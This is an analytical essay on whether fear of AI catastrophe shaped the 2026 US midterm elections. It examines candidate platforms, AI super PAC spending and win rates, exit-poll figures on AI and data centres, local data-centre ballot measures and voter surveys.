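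Bores's platform did address catastrophe. According to Transformer, it included mandatory reporting by developers, independent safety tests for the most advanced models, and contingency plans that might include a kill switch if AI development turned catastrophic. He also proposed taxing AI use and AI companies' shares to fund payments to displaced workers. But when NOTUS asked why voters would care, for *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*, he gave the example of a child who becomes obsessed with a chatbot. In an article for The Nation, he described the stakes as "our kids’ brains, our jobs, or our environment".

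The argument that AI poses an existential threat appeared in appeals to people who already accepted it. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on an effective altruism forum aimed at potential donors and volunteers, warned that his defeat would teach politicians not to stand up to companies building technologies "that pose existential threats". A typical voter in the district who had heard anything about Bores and AI had probably heard that he wanted to regulate it and that some very rich people objected.

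### McMorrow, Wiener and Rutinel

McMorrow, a state senator, announced her AI agenda as one of three main candidates for the Democratic nomination for US Senate in Michigan. Most of it was about work. Companies that automated jobs away would pay into a fund for retraining and apprenticeships, and a "token tax" on companies that use AI would help fund food aid and Medicaid. She also wanted stricter export controls on chips, human oversight of AI in hiring, healthcare and military technology, and pre-release reviews of the most advanced models by outside experts or the government. She told Transformer that those reviews started to "touch at some more of the existential questions".

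Transformer's article *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes conversations about other concerns. A minister at a campaign stop called AI "the greatest replacement" and asked about billionaires who steal data. McMorrow later described this as a fear of an "existential threat". A construction worker wanted to know whether the data centre he was building would be used to surveil him or to kill children abroad. People can use "existential" to mean that a way of life is ending, so a candidate may honestly report that voters raise existential fears when few of them have extinction in mind.

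McMorrow suspended her campaign on 5 July, when many Democrats already saw her as a long shot, according to the Associated Press (2026). She remained on the ballot and received 4% of the vote, BridgeDetroit reported. Abdul El-Sayed, a former public health official, narrowly beat Representative Haley Stevens (Cappelletti and Ganun, 2026, *After losing to Whitmer by 21 points, El-Sayed triumphs in Michigan*). He won the seat in November.

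This result does not show that voters rejected AI safety. According to The New Republic, El-Sayed had proposed much the same safeguard as McMorrow, a new agency patterned on the Food and Drug Administration that would evaluate models before release, along with protections against biological threats. Most of his AI agenda concerned data centres and their effects on electricity bills and tap water, but a Michigan Democrat who wanted safety reviews could have chosen him without giving them up. Stevens, the most moderate of the three on AI, also came close to winning.

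Wiener and Rutinel are the success stories for campaigners who want stricter rules. Bloomberg calls them the architects of two of the country's most sweeping state AI laws in its tally, but only Wiener's record has much to do with catastrophe. His 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, which it defines partly by the number of people who could die. The 2024 Colorado law that Rutinel sponsored is about discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending.

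Having a record on AI safety is different from campaigning on it, though. Wiener ran in San Francisco, one of the most Democratic districts in the country, where he had been a state senator since 2016 and was at least as well known for his housing laws. Voters had many reasons to support him unrelated to AI. Bloomberg didn't attribute his victory to any message about AI in its account of the race, and there is no obvious way to separate the effect of his AI law on the vote from that of the rest of his career.

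Rutinel's race was a better test in one respect, because he had to beat an incumbent Republican, Gabe Evans, in a swing district. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $600,000 against Evans and that Larsen's group spent $977,000 for Rutinel in the primary. But Evans had won the seat by less than a percentage point in 2024, so a Democrat needed only a small swing to take it, and the national swing to Democrats was far larger.

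Other candidates with AI messages also won. Axios reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah state Senate in June after campaigning against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, mentioned human extinction in his November victory speech, in a line about tech billionaires who build bunkers while warning of the risk. The line was at least as much about the billionaires as about extinction, and it came too late to affect the vote.

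### Why the networks' win rates say little

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won, according to the Bloomberg tally, as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, with two races still uncalled. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. At face value, the win rates of 59% for Public First, which favors stricter AI regulation, and 85% for Leading the Future, which favors lighter regulation, suggest that voters preferred lighter regulation.

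Much of the gap comes from which races each network entered. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. A super PAC that backed 40 candidates with a 97% chance of winning each, plus eight in toss-up races, would expect about 43 winners out of 48 even if its money had no effect. Crypto groups also backed likely winners in 2024. Of the 39 candidates endorsed by the advocacy group Stand With Crypto, 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning.

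The count of 41 also leaves out the race that mattered most to both sides. Bores was Leading the Future's most expensive target, but his defeat isn't included because the count covers only winners the network backed. Public First spent nearly a quarter of its money supporting him. Its co-founder, Brad Carson, called the result a "tactical defeat", according to The Information. Before the vote, he had told NOTUS that a very narrow loss would prove there was political support behind AI regulation, which is a weak test because his side could pass it by losing.

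The networks also funded some candidates who disagreed with them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails. A vote for McAdams by someone who wanted guardrails would still count as a success for Leading the Future, which wants fewer of them.

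*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal filings that by late October the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

### Competitive races

White, who tracks political spending by the crypto and AI industries, counts a general election as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or as leaning to one party. By the morning after the vote, news organisations had called twelve competitive races, and the side that crypto and AI super PACs supported had lost nine. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

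These totals combine AI and crypto spending, and most of the money is from crypto. More than $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending in one race, the Ohio Senate contest that the Democrat Sherrod Brown won. AI groups spent about $7 million in the nine lost races, roughly a tenth of the total. The totals also combine groups with opposing goals, since White puts Public First and Leading the Future in the same industry.

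The table excludes the three called races that involved only crypto money, leaving nine. Some of the money went to primaries earlier in the year.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
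| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for and $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout (R) | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
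| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

The Republican lost in eight of the nine races, whichever AI group was involved. Public First supported Marques in Alabama and opposed Evans in Colorado, and both lost. Knowing only that 2026 was a very good year for Democrats would have been enough to predict almost every result in the table. The same is true of the three races with only crypto money, which Republicans also lost.

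AI was an issue in a few of these contests. In South Carolina, Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*). A Democratic win there is surprising enough that a local issue may have contributed. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. But Democrats won Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and Texas on the same night, so the national swing may have mattered more than data centres.

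### Inferring voters' reasons from results

Vote totals don't show why people chose a candidate. Researchers can sometimes learn more by comparing a candidate's results with those of others from the same party in similar places. If candidates who ran on AI safety consistently did better than expected from their districts' past voting, their message might be the reason.

The 2026 results are unlikely to support such a comparison. If candidates typically finish about four points above or below what their district's partisanship predicts, because of scandals, money, local ties and luck, an average over ten candidates would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The invented district in the previous section produced gains of 0.9 and 2.3 points. Effects of that size could decide close elections but be too small to detect with ten candidates. The networks also tend to support promising candidates,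 so some of any advantage would predate the AI money.

Results from smaller areas wouldn't solve this. In the New York Assembly, Bores represented part of the East Side of Manhattan and Lasher the Upper West Side. A map of the primary would probably show each man doing best in and around his own district. Even if Bores had also done well in blocks where many people fear an AI catastrophe, the map couldn't show that those people voted for him.

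AI wasn't a strong enough issue for Bores to beat a rival backed by the governor, the outgoing congressman and $10 million. At most 35% of the primary's voters can have chosen him for his position on AI, and the real share must be well below that. But opposing the AI industry didn't ruin his candidacy. He began with a small following and won more than a third of the vote despite an $8 million campaign against him, though even more money was spent in his favour.

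We can't learn much about catastrophe worry from either limit. A New York primary voter who feared human extinction could choose between two supporters of the RAISE Act, after months of advertisements about Palantir, Trump and billionaires. If she voted for Lasher because he seemed better placed to fight Trump, another concern outweighed her fear of extinction. If she voted for him because she distrusted Anthropic, that fear may have decided her vote, but in the opposite direction from what campaigners expected.

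Ballot measures isolate a single issue better than candidate races do, because voters answer one question with no party or personal record attached. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures on election night. But the measures were local, and presumably reached the ballot mostly where opposition was already strong. Many people also oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

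## What voters said in the November 2026 exit polls

Almost 80,000 people answered the national exit poll for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won control of Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin), citing NBC News, reports that 23% of these voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News (2026) reported on election night that about nine in ten gave one of those two answers for corruption, and about as many did for the cost of living.

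Voters who called AI and data centres crucial backed House Democrats over Republicans by 66% to 31%. Among all voters, the split was about 54% to 44%. The gap could mean that AI won votes for Democrats, but it would also appear if Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the subject crucial.

### How the poll works and why its figures move

The research firm SSRS ran the poll for several news organisations, so NBC, CBS and ABC publish results from the same interviews under their own names. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) gives a margin of error of 0.6 points for the full sample. A purely random sample of 80,000 would have a margin of about 0.35 points. Exit polls have larger margins because interviewers meet voters in clusters at polling places and pollsters then weight the answers. This sample is about as informative as 27,000 people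 picked at random, still far more than any other survey on AI and voting.

The Associated Press puts the total higher, at more than 100,000 voters in all 50 states, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). The difference probably comes from extra interviews for state results.

SSRS interviews voters at polling places and also conducts interviews in the weeks before the election to include people who vote early or by post. The first figures come out before anyone knows the result. Pollsters later weight the answers to match the actual count, as Edwards-Levy (2025) explained about the previous year's poll in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*. If 56% of the people interviewed had voted Democratic and the count showed 54%, each Democratic voter would count for slightly less and each Republican voter for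 slightly more, which would also shift the poll's other figures.

The published shares imply that about 28% of people who voted for House Democrats and about 16% of those who voted for House Republicans called AI and data centres crucial. Moving two points of the electorate from one party to the other would therefore change the overall share, 23%, by only about a quarter of a point.

Weighting therefore can't explain a larger disagreement over another question, whether AI will do society more harm than good. CNN's early figure for voters who expected more harm was 57%, while Bloomberg's story in NDTV Profit cites NBC's exit poll for "two-thirds". The gap of about ten points more likely comes from how each outlet treated people who gave neither answer, or from loose rounding. Either way, a majority of voters were pessimistic about AI.

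### Calling an issue crucial

Voters could call as many issues crucial as they liked, so the 56% who gave AI and data centres one of the top two ratings did not necessarily put AI ahead of other issues. If about 90% gave the cost of living one of those ratings, at least 46% of voters must have rated both issues highly, which is more than four in five of those who did so for AI and data centres.

The two issues also overlapped in the campaign. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Lori Lodes, president of Climate Power, said data centres "really defined affordability for folks". A voter angry about her electricity bill could call both issues crucial because of that one complaint.

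When voters had to name their most important issue, the economy came first and democracy second, according to CBS News. A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

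The pollsters asked about AI and data centres together and didn't mention extinction, loss of control or mass harm, so a voter who feared losing control of AI would give the same answer as one who feared for the water supply. The other two AI questions that made the news, about harm to society and about a data centre in the voter's own community, didn't mention catastrophe either.

In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of registered voters said that AI could risk the future of humankind, a share that has barely changed since 2025. Only 23% of November's voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote. If the two samples held similar views, at least six in ten people who worried about catastrophe did not call AI and data centres crucial, even if everyone in the 23% shared that worry. The share who did not consider AI itself crucial is probably higher, since some of the 23% must have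 had only data centres in mind.

### The party problem

Exit polls also ask people which party they usually identify with, and few vote against that party. The table uses figures from ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) as of the morning after the vote. "Leaners" are people who call themselves independent but say they lean towards a party.

| Group | Share of voters | Voted for a House Democrat | Voted for a House Republican | Points added to the Democratic share |
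|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and leaners | 48% | 97% | 2% | 46.6 |
| Republicans and leaners | 44% | 6% | 92% | 2.6 |
| Independents and others | 8% | 55% | 33% | 4.4 |
| All voters | 100% | about 54% | about 44% | 53.6 |

Suppose that the people who called AI crucial were 62% Democrats, 30% Republicans and 8% independents, counting leaners with their parties, and that each group voted exactly as it did nationally. The Democratic share would be

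0.62 × 97 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.08 × 55 = 66.3%.

The same sum for Republicans gives 31.5%. That reproduces the 66–31 split without a single changed vote.

That mix is an assumption, because news organisations don't seem to have published the group's party make-up. It would require about 30% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans to have called the subject crucial. That is easy to believe, since Democrats are more likely to oppose local data centres and their candidates talked about them more.

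The opposite assumption is that voters who called AI crucial had the same party mix as the whole electorate, and that AI produced the entire gap by changing votes. In every 1,000 voters, 230 called AI crucial. With the national mix, those 230 would be about 110 Democrats, 101 Republicans and 18 independents. Of the 230, 152 (66%) voted Democratic. Democrats would supply 107 of those votes. Even if all 18 independents voted Democratic, about 26 more votes would have to come from Republicans. But in the ABC table, only about 26 Republicans in every 1,000 voters chose a House Democrat for any reason. Under this assumption, all of them would have called AI crucial, and none of the other 339 Republicans would have voted for a House Democrat.

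That is not credible, so the group must have contained a larger share of Democrats than the electorate did. This difference in party mix explains at least part of the gap and could explain all of it.

AI could still have changed some votes. If the group was 57% Democratic and 35% Republican, about 18% of its Republicans must have voted for a Democrat, compared with about 3% of other Republicans. If AI caused all of that difference, it changed roughly 12 votes in every 1,000. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so the margin would shift by about 2.4 points, which is enough to decide a close race. This is about the largest effect that seems plausible from the published totals, and it would still include voters who cared only about data centres.

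The party calculation can also miss an effect. A man who voted for Trump in 2024 and turned against Republicans over a data centre might now call himself an independent or even a Democrat, and would then appear to have voted as expected. Likewise, a Democrat who voted only because of the issue would be counted like any other Democrat. CBS News (2026) found that the national electorate was slightly more Democratic than in the previous two elections, but AI isn't among the reasons it gives for the election result. It describes the election as a referendum on Trump, with most voters saying that his tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration efforts had gone too far and military action against Iran was wrong.

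### Data that would separate the explanations

The pollsters could do most of this analysis with interviews they already have, by comparing Republicans who called AI crucial with Republicans who called it a minor factor or no factor. If 6% of both groups voted Democratic, party mix would explain the gap. If the shares were 18% and 3%, party mix would not explain why the first group voted differently.

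The sample is easily large enough to tell 6% from 18%. Some questions in ABC's table have about 79,500 answers and others about 39,500, so SSRS seems to have used more than one version of the questionnaire. If only the smaller number were asked about AI and 30% of those who called it crucial were Republicans, the sample would include about 2,700 of those Republicans.

Comparing voters within one party would still leave a problem. Republicans who had grown tired of Trump were more likely to vote Democratic, and they might also have held AI against him, since he backed data centres so strongly. The pollsters could reduce this problem by comparing people with the same opinion of Trump, the same 2024 vote and the same view of their own finances. Using the 2024 vote would also catch people who had changed the party they identified with.

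None of the published exit-poll results compares voters by how much they fear an AI catastrophe. Only interviews with the same people before and after the campaign could show whether concern about AI came before a change in their vote. Those interviews would need separate questions on extinction, lost jobs and local data centres to show anything about catastrophe.

### Republicans who opposed a data centre and voted Republican

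Data centres are a better test of party loyalty than AI in general, because the exit poll asked voters about building one in their own community. Nationally, 76% were opposed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of a local data centre voted for Democrats. Most self-identified Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted mostly for Republican candidates.

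According to ABC, 6% of people who called themselves Republicans voted for a House Democrat. If only half of Republicans opposed a local data centre, and every Republican who voted Democratic was one of them, then 12% of the Republican opponents voted Democratic. So at least seven in eight did not, and the true share was surely higher, since people had many other reasons to vote against the party that year.

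Some of those Republicans may have felt no conflict between opposing data centres and supporting their party's candidates, many of whom had distanced themselves from unrestricted data centre construction by election day. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, once called his state the "epicenter of AI development" but said in 2026 that it would stop issuing new permits. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wanted a moratorium and repeatedly attacked the pause as one "in name only".

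The Ohio Senate race is the strongest evidence that a Republican lost his seat because of data centres. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and won by about 50% to 45%. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) quotes a memo in which the Republican committee that runs Senate campaigns called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and the biggest problem in the race. The memo was internal and became public after Axios obtained it, so the committee had no reason to exaggerate for the public, though campaign staff often prefer to blame an issue rather than a candidate or a president. CBS News found that Ohio voters who opposed a local data centre voted for Brown, but so did younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly.

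Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election advertisements about data centres, almost all of them negative, according to AdImpact figures in International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. The advertisements could have changed votes, but they could also have led people who had already decided to tell interviewers that data centres were a major factor.

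Counts of winning candidates don't help much. In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, written for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count at least 47 people who ran for Congress on a federal data centre moratorium and won, including 17 who took seats from Republicans. They don't say how many candidates with the same promise lost, so we can't compare the group's win rate with that of other Democrats, who also did very well.

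### Local votes on data centres

Dozens of towns and cities voted directly on data centres on the same day, and unlike poll answers, these votes had consequences. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. About half of the measures were in Ohio, and the rest were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin.

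Other totals range up to 47. Bloomberg says 43 cities voted for restrictions, and Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* gives 43 out of 44. Trackers published at different stages of the count and didn't all include the same measures. One list of 41 includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. Every list still has only one clear defeat.

The most common data centre measure on Midwestern ballots was a cap on electricity demand, usually 25 megawatts, which allows ordinary data centres but excludes the very large ones that AI companies want. Some measures imposed a 180-day pause, and others required voters' consent before a large project could go ahead. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers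 on the Ballot* (2026).

| Place | What voters decided on | Vote for the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Granville, Ohio | Ban on all data centre construction | More than 82% |
| Alhambra, California | Ban on new data centres | 82% |
| Joliet, Illinois | Restrictions on data centres | Nearly 80% |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Ban on centres above 25 megawatts | More than 78% |
| Edgewater, Florida | Ban on new data centres | 77% |
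| Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio | Outright bans | 76–77% |
| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Ban on centres above 25 megawatts | More than 76% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Public hearings before large industrial projects | Rejected |

Harwood voters rejected one of the mildest proposals, which would have required hearings, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. That doesn't mean they would welcome a data centre.

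Slade and colleagues put the total at 265,967 votes, 77% of them for a restriction. The electorate was small; the two main Senate candidates in Texas together received about 36 times as many votes. The places that voted are also far from a random sample. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and an initiative needs people who are already angry enough to collect signatures. In Upper Sandusky, organizers needed only 212 valid signatures and got 229.

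### What the towns gave up

Voters in Sunbury, a city of fewer than 9,000 people, blocked a $2 billion data centre that Amazon had planned, Common Dreams reports. They gave up construction work and future tax revenue, and they had probably heard the case for the project. Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes data centres, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 nationwide.

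The 77% in the local votes is almost the same as the 76% of voters nationally who told the exit poll that they opposed a data centre in their community. This suggests that support did not fall as it did for Washington State's carbon tax, which lost about 20 points over its campaigns. If the towns with measures were more hostile to data centres than average to begin with, the measures may have lost some support during the campaigns, but not nearly enough to be defeated.

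Voters gave up less than the price of the projects suggests. Property tax breaks for the Sunbury centre could have lasted more than 30 years, delaying much of the revenue. In Upper Sandusky, residents had pushed the developer of a $900 million project to withdraw its zoning request before the vote, so there was no immediate project to lose. Critics also argue that data centres raise electricity bills and create few jobs, and voters who believe this would expect a ban to save money.

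Voters could also choose only between the restriction and current rules, so the result can't show how many in Sunbury would have accepted a data centre that paid for its own power and limited its noise. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for a local ban fell by a third when the alternative came with guardrails.

The local votes are most informative when compared with the House results. A Republican who didn't want a data centre nearby could vote against one and for her party's candidates on the same ballot paper. In a town with the same party mix as the national electorate, Democrats would be 48% of voters. Even if all of them voted for a restriction, a 77% majority would need another 29 points from the remaining 52% of voters, which is more than half of Republicans and independents combined. Roughly the same share of Republicans say they oppose local data centres. People acted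 on the concern when that meant giving up a local project, but seldom when it would have meant voting against their party.

### Whether AI risk featured

The local campaigns were mostly about the effects of large industrial buildings. A National Law Review article for developers seeking approval lists power, water, noise and land use as the main concerns. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people on the doorstep in northern Florida almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. In Joliet, where warehouses and lorries already pollute Black and Latino neighbourhoods, the vote was part of a long fight over who has to live with dirty industry. Trey Dockendorf, who helped organise the Sunbury campaign, said the ban gave residents "more of a say".

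Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager, worries about advanced AI and runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants stronger safeguards. But he didn't mention extinction or loss of control when he described the vote to Nazzaro and Frazin. He said data centres stood for voters' fear of "being replaced by AI", losing their livelihoods and paying more for energy, and for the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs".

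A local ban is also a poor way to prevent catastrophe. If Sunbury turns Amazon away, the company can build in another town, and analysts quoted by the Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states. That would satisfy a resident who fears noise but do almost nothing for one who fears an uncontrollable AI system, which can run anywhere. Many bans together could matter more. More than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the election, and Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity. Someone who fears catastrophe could therefore sensibly vote for a local ban as part of a wider effort to slow AI, but it is hard to find evidence that many people thought of it that way.

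Some voters may have opposed data centres because they had no other way to express a general fear of AI. No ballot that day seems to have offered a vote on safety tests for advanced systems, and data centres are one of the few parts of the industry that people can see. CBS News found that voters' views about data centres were linked to their views about AI. Fear of AI could make people oppose data centres, or a dispute over a data centre could give them a low opinion of AI.

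A statewide vote would avoid some of the selection problem, because it would include voters in places where nobody had organised a petition. A proposal in Ohio failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot, but campaigners may try again. Voters in Arkansas and North Dakota are due to vote on further measures in December.

### Surveys that ask people for their reasons

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that 65% of adults opposed building data centres in their communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. The article was written by the researchers who ran the survey in August 2026. They questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults and had them explain their views in their own words.

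| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI and the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

Open-ended questions show what people have in mind better than a list does, because a list can suggest worries they hadn't thought of. The 13% who distrust AI make up at most a fifth of the opponents if that figure is a share of all respondents, and about an eighth if it is a share of opponents only. Worry about catastrophe could account for only part of either figure, because the category also includes dislike of the companies. One respondent in this category wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale, which could refer to a catastrophe or to a much more ordinary harm.

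The survey addresses the party problem more fully than the exit poll does. Among opponents of data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The researchers report that opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after they accounted for partisanship, ideology and demographics. Party mix therefore probably doesn't explain the whole association, at least for data centres.

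But the article doesn't give the size of the remaining association, and a single survey can't show whether voters' views on data centres or their choice of candidate came first. Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres throughout the summer, and voters who already liked a candidate may have adopted her view. The researchers write only that Republicans' links with an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses. Their respondents were also stating voting intentions in August, more than two months before the election.

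Two groups with a stake in the results commissioned surveys after the election. Demand Progress, which opposes preemption of state AI laws, used YouGov Blue, YouGov's branch for Democratic and progressive clients. Climate Power, which campaigns on energy and climate, hired Hart Research, a Democratic polling firm. Both sponsors would like the new Congress to believe that voters want it to restrict the AI industry. Neither has much reason to find out how many of those voters feared extinction, because votes cast over electricity bills would support their case just as well.

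Another weakness of surveys taken after an election is that respondents have already heard other people explain the result. Within days, news outlets across the country had reported that data centres helped defeat the Republicans. A voter who had barely thought about AI in October could easily remember it as one of her reasons by mid-November.
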